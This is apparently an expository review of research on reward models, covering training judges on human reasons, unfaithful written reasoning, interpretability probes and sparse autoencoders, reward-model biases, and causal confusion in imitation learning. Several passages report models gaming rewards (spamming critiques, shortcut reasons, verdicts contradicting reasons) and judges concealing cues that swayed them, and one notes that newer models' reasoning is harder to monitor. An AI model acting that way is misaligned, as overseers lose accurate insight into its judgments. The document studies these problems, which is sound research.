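The percentages above depend on how flawed critiques are identified. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with the human one, and they checked this method by labelling 49 critiques by hand. Gemini agreed with their labels on 45 when it compared the main points of the two critiques, but on only 36 when it judged the critique without seeing the human one, so access to a person's reasons clearly helped. Because Gemini still made four errors, some of the critiques counted as flawed were probably sound, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

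### Rewarding the reasons

Both teams then used human reasons in training. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward is a product:

reward = (score for reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

The score for reasons depends on how many of the model's reasons match human ones and where the matches appear in its list. For each match, the researchers calculate the share of the model's reasons up to that point that matched. They add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose the checklist has four human reasons and the model matches three of them, in positions 1, 2 and 4 of its list. Its score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4, or .69. If the matches were in positions 3, 4 and 5, the score would be .36. A model with no matching reasons scores 0, even if its verdict is right.

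The researchers compared this with training on verdicts alone, using the same procedure for both. For the larger of their two models, adding reasons raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on the RM-Bench benchmark and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse:

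| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | .25 | .21 | .37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | .24 | .17 | .25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

During training, both versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts. The version trained only on verdicts stopped checking details and wrote more reasons such as "Response B is more detailed". This may be because checking an answer takes extra work and the reward didn't depend on it. The gain from training on reasons was much smaller for creative writing (.01) than for HelpSteer3 (.12), which supplied the training data. The model may have learned more about what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention than about how people judge in general.

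Wang and colleagues use a milder rule. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right one earns 1, and a right one with a good critique earns a bonus. A critique is good enough if its F1 score, a measure of overlap, exceeds .5:

F1 = 2 × (matching points) / (human points + model points)

If a person made three main points and the model makes four, two of which match, the F1 score is 4/7, or .57, and the model gets the bonus. If the model adds a fifth point that matches nothing, the score falls to .50 and it loses the bonus. Unlike rationale consistency, this measure penalises unmatched extra points. The team had first tried counting only the share of human points that the model found, and the model learned to produce a huge number of critiques. Even with F1, the model came to repeat the same critique during long training runs, so the team told the matching model to check for repetition.

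Few datasets contain written critiques, so the team also trained a second model to predict the reward on comparisons that have only a verdict. They had to keep retraining it as the reward model's critiques changed, because a version they did not retrain became steadily less accurate.

A small reward model averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the bonus for critiques and 61.6% without it. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more varied and more critical, using words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

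Each team also used its reward model to train a chatbot. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, chatbots trained with the improved reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the version trained on verdicts. On harder general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. In Wang and colleagues' test, the chatbot trained with the improved reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Other language models judged the comparisons, so the result may partly reflect preferences they share with the reward model.

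### Are people's reasons the right standard?

A model can't always reach a rationale consistency of 1. If it gives five reasons, it can match at most five of the seven on the longest checklists, for a score of .71. More importantly, a second person might not match the checklist very well either. To interpret a model's score of .4, we would want to know how an annotator scores against a checklist made from other annotators' comments.

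The checklists also leave out some of what people said. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults and to drop comments that conflicted, so a model gets credit for noticing a strength only if the checklist states it as the other answer's weakness. In one comparison, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, apparently confusing two of her ministers, Douglas Hurd and Geoffrey Howe. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped the comment because it did not criticise either answer, so a model that made the same observation would get no credit for it.

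People can also support the same verdict with different reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text and later whether it followed from a picture, and explained each judgment. When an annotator's label stayed the same, the reason changed in 157 of the 391 pairs of explanations that the researchers could classify, or about 40%. This rate is likely higher than it would be for repeated judgments of the same text, because the evidence changed from words to a picture and the researchers picked cases where the pattern of disagreement shifted. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators have favourite kinds of reasons.

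The checklists may not even record why the annotators chose as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the choice-blindness experiment with AI answers, and annotators missed 91% of the swaps.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid human explanations altogether. They point out that a reason can differ from a person's and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, scores a model's reasons on three questions:

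- *Soundness*: does the evidence support each claim, and do the conclusions follow?
- *Coverage*: do the reasons deal with the differences that matter most?
- *Decision support*: are the reasons enough to settle the verdict?

The third score uses the worst case consistent with the model's reasons. Suppose accuracy counts for 60% of the verdict and clarity for 40%, with each rated from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). A model chooses A and shows that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy, but doesn't mention clarity. B could be far clearer, so the worst case for A is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, and the reasons don't establish that A is better overall. If the model also showed that the answers were equally clear, the worst case would be 0.3, which supports A.

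Sun and colleagues trained models to prefer high-scoring judgments. Compared with training on verdicts from the same data, this raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 60.9% to 64.1% for one model and from 51.2% to 54.8% for another. Rewarding good reasons can therefore improve verdicts without human reasons to copy. This weakens the case that the models in the Alibaba results improved because they came to judge more like people. They may have improved because the reward made them look for evidence, and people's comments happened to contain some. DeCert still needs a standard for which differences matter, and it relies on a language model that can have blind spots.

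### Did the written reasons cause the verdict?

Even if a model's reasons match a sensible checklist, the model may have reached its verdict another way. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward based only on text can't distinguish faithful reasoning from a justification invented afterwards. This limitation applies to all three training methods above, since each rewards what the model writes.

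Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with invented labels, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, and never mentioned the date in its reasons. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either.

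An explanation can leave out a cue that changed the verdict, and it can also include one that barely affected it. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

These were older models, and the required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason can't have caused the choice. Generative reward models usually write their reasons first, so the reasons could influence the choice. But a model may settle on an answer before it starts writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a *pre-committed answer*, and cites evidence that models sometimes give the same correct answer when researchers remove the written reasoning.

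Models vary greatly in how much their answers depend on the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined which written steps a model needed to reach its answer. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks but only 24% on the sixth, medical questions. The tasks included classifying film reviews and solving school mathematics problems, so the rates for judging pairs of answers could be quite different. A low rate is also ambiguous, because removing one step may not change the answer if another step makes the same point.

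However, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers can raise accuracy without making the written reasoning any more important to the answer. Training first on a small set of expert reasoning helped, as did adding a direct reward for reasoning that affects the answer. The Alibaba teams reward reasons that resemble people's but don't directly reward reasoning that affects the answer, so a model could in principle learn to write those reasons without changing how it reaches its verdicts.

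The improvement in accuracy is some evidence that the model learned more than how to write better explanations, because that alone would not have led it to choose better answers. But *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also reports that when the model was rewarded only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the scores for reasons and verdict fixed this by requiring the model to get both right, though the verdict still might not depend on the reasons.

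Models can also produce plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make. Wu told 15 model judges, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine almost always corrected the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it could see the reasons it had written earlier, but 51.7% of the time when it had given only a label. It seems to have relied more on its earlier text than on any lasting grasp of why it had chosen that answer.

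One remedy is to make the verdict depend on written evidence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models first write notes on each summary of a document, with supporting quotations but no verdict. The models then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them. The test used pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words and carried false labels about which kind of program wrote them. When the researchers revealed the true labels, models that judged in the ordinary way changed their verdict 76–85% of the time, compared with 5–22% when they used fixed notes.

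Part of that difference may come from ties. With fixed notes and no labels, the models called 82–94% of the pairs equal, which was the right answer for these summaries. In the ordinary procedure they almost never did. It is not yet clear whether fixed notes work as well when one answer is better. A model that already favours one answer could also select quotations for its notes that support that answer.

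*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) separates three claims about information inside a model judge: that researchers can read it from the model's activity, that altering it changes the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach the verdict. A written reason that matches a person's establishes none of these. If o3 writes that an ad exceeds the length limit, its activity probably encodes the length, but researchers would have to shorten the ad or alter the relevant activity to find out whether the length affected the verdict.

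## What do the insides of reward models respond to?

Even if a reward model writes no reasons, researchers can record every number it computes to produce a score. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from those numbers. They can also use a *sparse autoencoder* to split the numbers into thousands of features and work out what each feature represents. Without looking inside the model, they can change one quality of an answer, such as its length, and measure how much the score changes.

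The only way to tell whether a property found by a probe affects the score is to change the answer or the network and see whether the score changes. The same is true of written reasons.

### Readable and used

In a scalar reward model, the last step is a weighted sum. The network turns the prompt and the answer into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, h, and multiplies each one by a fixed weight:

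score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Suppose the score depended on only two numbers: h₁, which tracks accuracy and has a weight of 2, and h₂, which tracks length and has a weight of 0. A probe could read an answer's length from h₂, but doubling h₂ would not change the score. Real reward models probably contain a lot of such unused information, because developers build them from language models, which must track tone, topic and much else to predict the next word. A probe can also miss a property that the network uses, if the network encodes it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

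Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks. For each task, they froze a reward model, ran about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers through it, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from h. They then measured its accuracy on about 1,000 new answers. The table compares a baseline made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with a reward model that other developers trained from the same chat model on a large preference dataset. Each task in the table has two possible labels.

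| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 79.1% |
| Reward model | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |

The averages are 75.2% and 79.6%, so large-scale preference training made these properties only slightly easier to read. Harmlessness was the only one that improved by more than five points. (The paper is unclear about how much preference training the baseline had, if any.)

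Some of the accuracies may mean very little. The probes for five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the probes always chose it.

Wang, Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons each and used each to train a separate copy of the same language model. For all six properties, probe accuracy on a harder, three-label version of the tasks correlated above .8 with how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. MRMBench can therefore help choose between reward models using little compute. The correlations are weak evidence that the reward models' scores depend on the six properties, because a reward model with more training data would probably do better on both measures anyway.

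The same paper proposes identifying which property a reward model relied on for a given answer by measuring how close the answer's h lies to the typical h of labelled examples. For instance, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies close to the examples from the harmlessness task. But closeness only shows which examples the answer resembles, and the score may not depend on that resemblance. The measure seems useful for spotting unfamiliar answers. When the researchers ignored scores for answers far from all labelled examples, the trained model's win rate rose from about 57% to 62.5%, whereas ignoring the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%.

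There is clearer evidence that much of the relevant information can be read from a model's activity before any reward training. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) left Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B unchanged and trained only a small scoring network, with about 130,000 parameters, on its activity, using 1,000 labelled examples. On tests of truthfulness and safety, this network did better than most of the reward models it was compared with, whose training had adjusted 39 to 108 million parameters. Some of the information the network used may have come from the chat model's earlier training to follow instructions. Either way, reward training may do less to teach a network to recognise good qualities than to set how much each one counts, which a probe can't measure.

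### Splitting activity into features

To use a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds its own categories. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's internal activity, x, from a long list of features, z, of which only a few can be active at once:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

The matrix W computes a strength for each feature, and TopK keeps the K strongest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix V then rebuilds the activity from the remaining features, and b is a fixed offset. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the rebuilt activity, x̂. Because so few features can be active for any one text, each tends to specialise. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

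Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this with reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. To find the ones related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over the answers people chose (h⁺) and over the answers people rejected (h⁻), then calculated:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 50, a feature with totals of 80 and 20 scores .40, while one with totals of 4 and 1 scores .05. GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, over 80% of GPT-4o's ratings matched people's exactly, and none differed by more than two points on the five-point scale.

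Even so, a feature's name can mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score is .59, which by the formula means the feature was more active in the answers people chose. Perhaps it responds to refusals that explain why a request is harmful, nearly the opposite of what the name suggests.

The researchers then reversed the labels on the small share of comparisons where the safety features most strongly favoured the chosen answer. Reward models trained on the altered data did much worse on safety and about the same on general chat. The features can therefore be used to find comparisons that matter for learning about safety. Testing whether the original reward model's scores depend on the features would require altering the features themselves.

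Comparing good answers with bad ones can also identify features that reflect some other difference between them. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's activity on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from reinforcement learning. Their autoencoder seemed to find features for good reasoning. The features that best distinguished the two groups gave a separation of .79, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are completely distinct. With all 16,384 features, the separation was .005.

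However, 99% of the high-reward texts contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts, and the high-reward texts were typically more than twice as long. Given one text from each group, a simple classifier that used only their words and phrases would rank the high-reward text higher 75–83% of the time. A classifier that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer would do so about 70% of the time. None of the features from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text separated the groups. The researchers concluded that their features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

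This was a language model, not a reward model, but the problem could affect SAFER too. In safety data, the chosen answer is often a refusal, and refusals tend to use stock phrases. A feature that responds to an apology would get a high score even if it had little to do with harm. Running a plain text classifier on the same comparisons would be an easy way to check for this.

### Features that make up the score

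Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the question of whether a reward model uses its features by building the score out of them. Their design, called SARM, keeps the lower half of a language model, passes its activity at the end of the answer through an autoencoder, and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

This resembles one of Hoffman's formulas, except that SARM computes its score this way, while Hoffman fitted his formulas to verdicts without seeing how they were reached. So anyone can list the features that raised or lowered a particular SARM score, and by how much. A feature that GPT-4o described as unethical, illegal or harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

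The researchers then multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Scores for the safe answers to safety prompts rose, and scores for everything else hardly changed. Some change was expected, since the weight is part of the sum, but the stability of the other scores means that the feature was active mainly on the kind of text it was named for.

This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

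The features' names are only approximate. The feature named "ethical considerations" also activates on a routine offer to answer more questions, and the one named "derogatory and offensive" activates on a mild joke about sausages. SARM also explains only the last step, from features to score. The text first passes through half a language model, and the weights don't explain why that half activates one feature and not another.

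Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, look for features without access to the reward model. They collect a chatbot's answers from before and after preference training and train a new network to score the later answers higher. They then split its scores into features and look for ones that are unusually strong in answers known to have earned undeservedly high scores. In their tests, the new network's scores correlated .89 or more with the true ones. But they acknowledge that different reward functions can produce the same chatbot. The new network is only a paramorphic model of the reward model, so a shortcut found in it may not exist in the original.

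### Every possible one-word answer

Most tests of a reward model use a sample of answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead tested every possible answer that was one *token* long. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol in a model's vocabulary. They used ten openly available reward models, each with a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, to score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

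A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. Another from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, gave its highest scores to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The researchers suspect these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety datasets, so the models learned to give them low scores even in harmless contexts.

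The researchers compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged .29 between a reward model and the website's users, which means their rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. It averaged .55 between two reward models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

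The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it around 320th on average. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models put it around 6,600th out of more than 7,000 items.

Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. The website's users saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and were not a representative sample. The models were trained on other people's choices, mostly between full answers rather than single words. The ranking of "Black people" is harder to attribute to the comparison, because hate speech detectors are also known to flag neutral mentions of minority groups.

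### Same comparisons, different base models

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" is part of a wider pattern. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked two groups of words that psychologists use. *Agency* words concern individual achievement, such as "success", and *communion* words concern relationships, such as "friends". On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

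The same difference appeared in the language models underneath. If Gemma gives a word the probability p as an answer and Llama gives it q, the researchers compared them with this formula:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor is positive when Llama gives the word a higher probability. The first factor reduces the influence of words that neither model is likely to produce. If p is 10% and q is 40%, the result is .25 × 1.39, or about .35. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the ratio is far larger but the result is only about .000003. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, and "freedom" scored above "love" in every pair.

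They then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, the two models were close after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed from the others. Another team's reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

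These experiments are better evidence than the comparison with EloEverything because they don't depend on finding the right people to compare with. Both reward models learned from the same people's choices, so wherever they rank words differently, at most one of them can match those people, whatever they value. The choices may have contained too little about love and freedom to determine a ranking, so each network would have kept the one it started with. Chance determined which rules the copies of BERT learned from the same examples, but here the base model determined the ranking, so the result is predictable, and training another copy from the same base model won't remove it.

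### Changing one quality at a time

Full answers have many qualities at once, and researchers have tried to separate them much as Hoffman did with clinicians. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label each text in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons for 19 features, including harmlessness and eloquence. They then regressed a reward model's scores on those labels. With the other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. Before the model was trained on these comparisons, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 over the same training.

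These weights can mislead when cues overlap, as Hoffman's could. Graphs of score against length, like the one in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), can also mislead, because longer solutions to mathematics problems may score higher for being more complete. Researchers avoid this problem by editing answers so that one quality changes and the others stay the same.

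Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one example, a plain answer about the health benefits of exercise mentions blood pressure and body weight, while the version with more jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" instead. A language model wrote the jargon version, then rewrote it to remove the jargon. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any other changes the model tended to make, such as tidier grammar, would affect both equally.

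The test only works if the edits are good, and it is harder to remove a quality than to add one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated edits out of 10. Edits made with a simple rewrite request averaged 9.4 for adding a quality and 8.0 for removing one. A more careful procedure raised the average for removal to 9.3. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects edits that change too much of the wording, with stricter limits for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong.

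### Do people have the same biases?

Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 edited pairs for every quality, and took the majority's choice. They tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Some of this is unavoidable, because another three people would sometimes have voted differently. But the rate varied a lot from one quality to another:

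- For *jargon* and *vagueness*, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. They favoured both qualities much more often than people did.
- For *lists*, they disagreed on only about 15%. People must therefore have favoured lists nearly as often as the reward models did.
- For *flattery*, the reward models picked the flattering version about as often as people, who did so roughly half the time. The general-purpose judges picked it about 75–85% of the time.

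The reward models therefore differ from human judges in how they respond to jargon and vagueness, but they share people's preference for lists, which may not be a bias, since lists can make an answer easier to read. Flattery is harder to classify, because the models picked the flattering version about as often as people did but disagreed with them on a substantial share of the pairs. This can happen because two judges who each pick the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs could agree on every pair or on none.

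The reward models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, which would be a good reason to choose it. When the edits added jargon without adding expertise, people mostly stopped favouring it, but the reward models did not. Working reward models have been found to take the same kind of shortcut by using length in place of accuracy. However, different people judged the edits and labelled the training data, so some of the gap between people and models may come from a difference in taste.

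Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the edited answer was the wrong choice. The average gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while overall accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, stayed about the same. A developer who checked only label accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

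People seem to share reward models' bias toward longer answers, but in a weaker form. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to choose longer answers, and that preference training greatly amplifies a slight tendency of this kind in the data. It also cites a finding that one of the best predictors of people's choices is whether an answer matches the user's beliefs. A reward model that favours agreement may therefore have learned its labellers' habits correctly, though this is still a fault if the labellers would reject the habit on reflection.

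People and reward models can also share a bias for different reasons. In the study of one-word answers, reward models tended to score more common words higher, much as people tend to like things they have seen often. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. They suspect that it comes from the base model, which had learned to give common words a high probability. If so, the reward models' bias would come from training in next-word prediction, whereas people's would come from repeated exposure.

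Some disagreements with people may be improvements. The reward model in *SEAL* disagreed with the human label on 26% of the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the comparisons where the reward model matched that label both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of those where it didn't match either time. Many of those labels may have been wrong. A model fitted to many choices can smooth out such mistakes, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did. The two AI systems may also share a blind spot. Labelling mistakes can't explain all the disagreement, because rewriting the texts in a more positive tone often made it worse.

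### The limits of looking inside

Researchers can now identify some of what a reward model responds to, but they are far from fully explaining how it reaches a score. *SAFER* examines one layer of a network, and SARM accounts for one step. Even a more complete explanation might not be the only one that fits, since researchers studying much smaller networks have found several explanations for the same network.

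Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer treat full explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. The team now prioritizes work that is likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months.

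Lindsey also argues that internal methods are becoming more necessary because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If developers build generative reward models from systems like these, the reasons the reward models write may reveal even less about how they reach their verdicts.

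Nearly all the reward models in these studies are also small and openly available, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Christian, Kirk and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major lab had openly released a reward model. Larger models may also show effects like the inherited preference for "freedom" or "love", because the gap between Llama and Gemma language models generally widened as the models got bigger.

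## Do models that imitate people's choices reproduce their reasoning?

An imitation learner, which is a model trained to copy people's actions, can predict a person's next action almost perfectly and still fail when it acts by itself. This can happen because the model may rely on a cue that accompanied the person's reason for acting, rather than on the reason itself. Researchers first studied this failure in driving and robotics. Psychologists now disagree about how much it affects Centaur, a language model that learned to predict people's choices from more than 10 million examples.

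### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One network's training images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other network trains on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both copy the recordings closely, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, whereas the driver brakes for pedestrians and the light comes on as a result. Researchers now call this problem causal confusion.

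Suppose a network learns to drive from a recording of 300 frames. The driver brakes once, for 30 frames in a row, and each frame shows the brake light as the previous action left it. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. It is right on the other 298 frames, or 99.3%. If a network that looked for pedestrians misjudged more than two frames, training would favour the rule based on the light. But when a network using that rule drives the car itself, the light starts off, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

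Extra information normally shouldn't hurt, because a network can learn to ignore what it doesn't need. It does no harm on new recordings of the same driver, where the light still goes with braking, but it causes trouble once the network's own actions start to determine what it sees. The network then causes a form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it encounters later.

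De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several standard control tasks and Atari games by showing the learner the expert's previous action. In Pong, they printed it as a small number on the screen. Networks given the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than those without it, but played worse. The paper also reproduces results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the driver better than one without it but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). In both cases, a developer who chose the network that better predicted held-out human behaviour would have chosen the one that performed worse.

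*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the most common way that models imitate people's choices without their reasoning. In this "copycat problem", an imitator that sees recent history learns to repeat the previous action. Repetition is a good prediction in most tasks because people seldom change what they are doing from one fraction of a second to the next. It fails when they do change, and those moments are often the important ones.

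Finding the real reason for an action requires separating it from whatever accompanies it. If a passenger switched on the brake light by hand, the driver would not brake, which would show that the light is not the reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues used an easier method. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, so that with ten inputs it could follow 1,024 different policies. Then they either ran some of these policies and recorded how well each did, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most. The second approach needed far fewer questions than the usual remedy, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into.

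Causal confusion is still a problem for robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, add a small network to a large robot model to correct its movements. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's movement and the one the robot intended:

correction = operator's movement − robot's intended movement

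Suppose the robot intends to move 5 mm and the operator moves 3 mm, so the small network should output a correction of −2 mm. If the network receives the 5 as an input, it can work out the 3 from the camera image and subtract the 5. The final movement is then 5 + (3 − 5) = 3, and the robot's contribution cancels out. The small network has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections, leaving the large model's abilities unused. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction this way is the same problem as copying the operator from scratch, however much data there is.

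Their solution is to hide the robot's intended movement from the small network. In a test that involved plugging a connector into a socket, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. They also note that the name "causal confusion" is disputed, since at least one earlier paper attributes such failures instead to the shift that comes from a model acting on its own outputs. The two explanations are compatible, because the network relies on the wrong cue during training and the shift turns this into bad driving.

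### Ten million choices

A language model that simulates a person is like the driving network because each choice it makes becomes part of its input for the next one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and usually its result. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees that differ in leafiness, and the text records which key they pressed and how many points they earned.

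The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they trained to predict only the words that recorded a person's choice. They measured the fit with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 on people whose data it had not seen. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made. The table converts the main results in the same way and compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for each kind of experiment.

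| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar experiment with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 19% | 15% | none |

In the second row, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the original story. In the third, people chose among three options in a task that Centaur had been trained on with only two. Centaur also fitted behaviour well in six further experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

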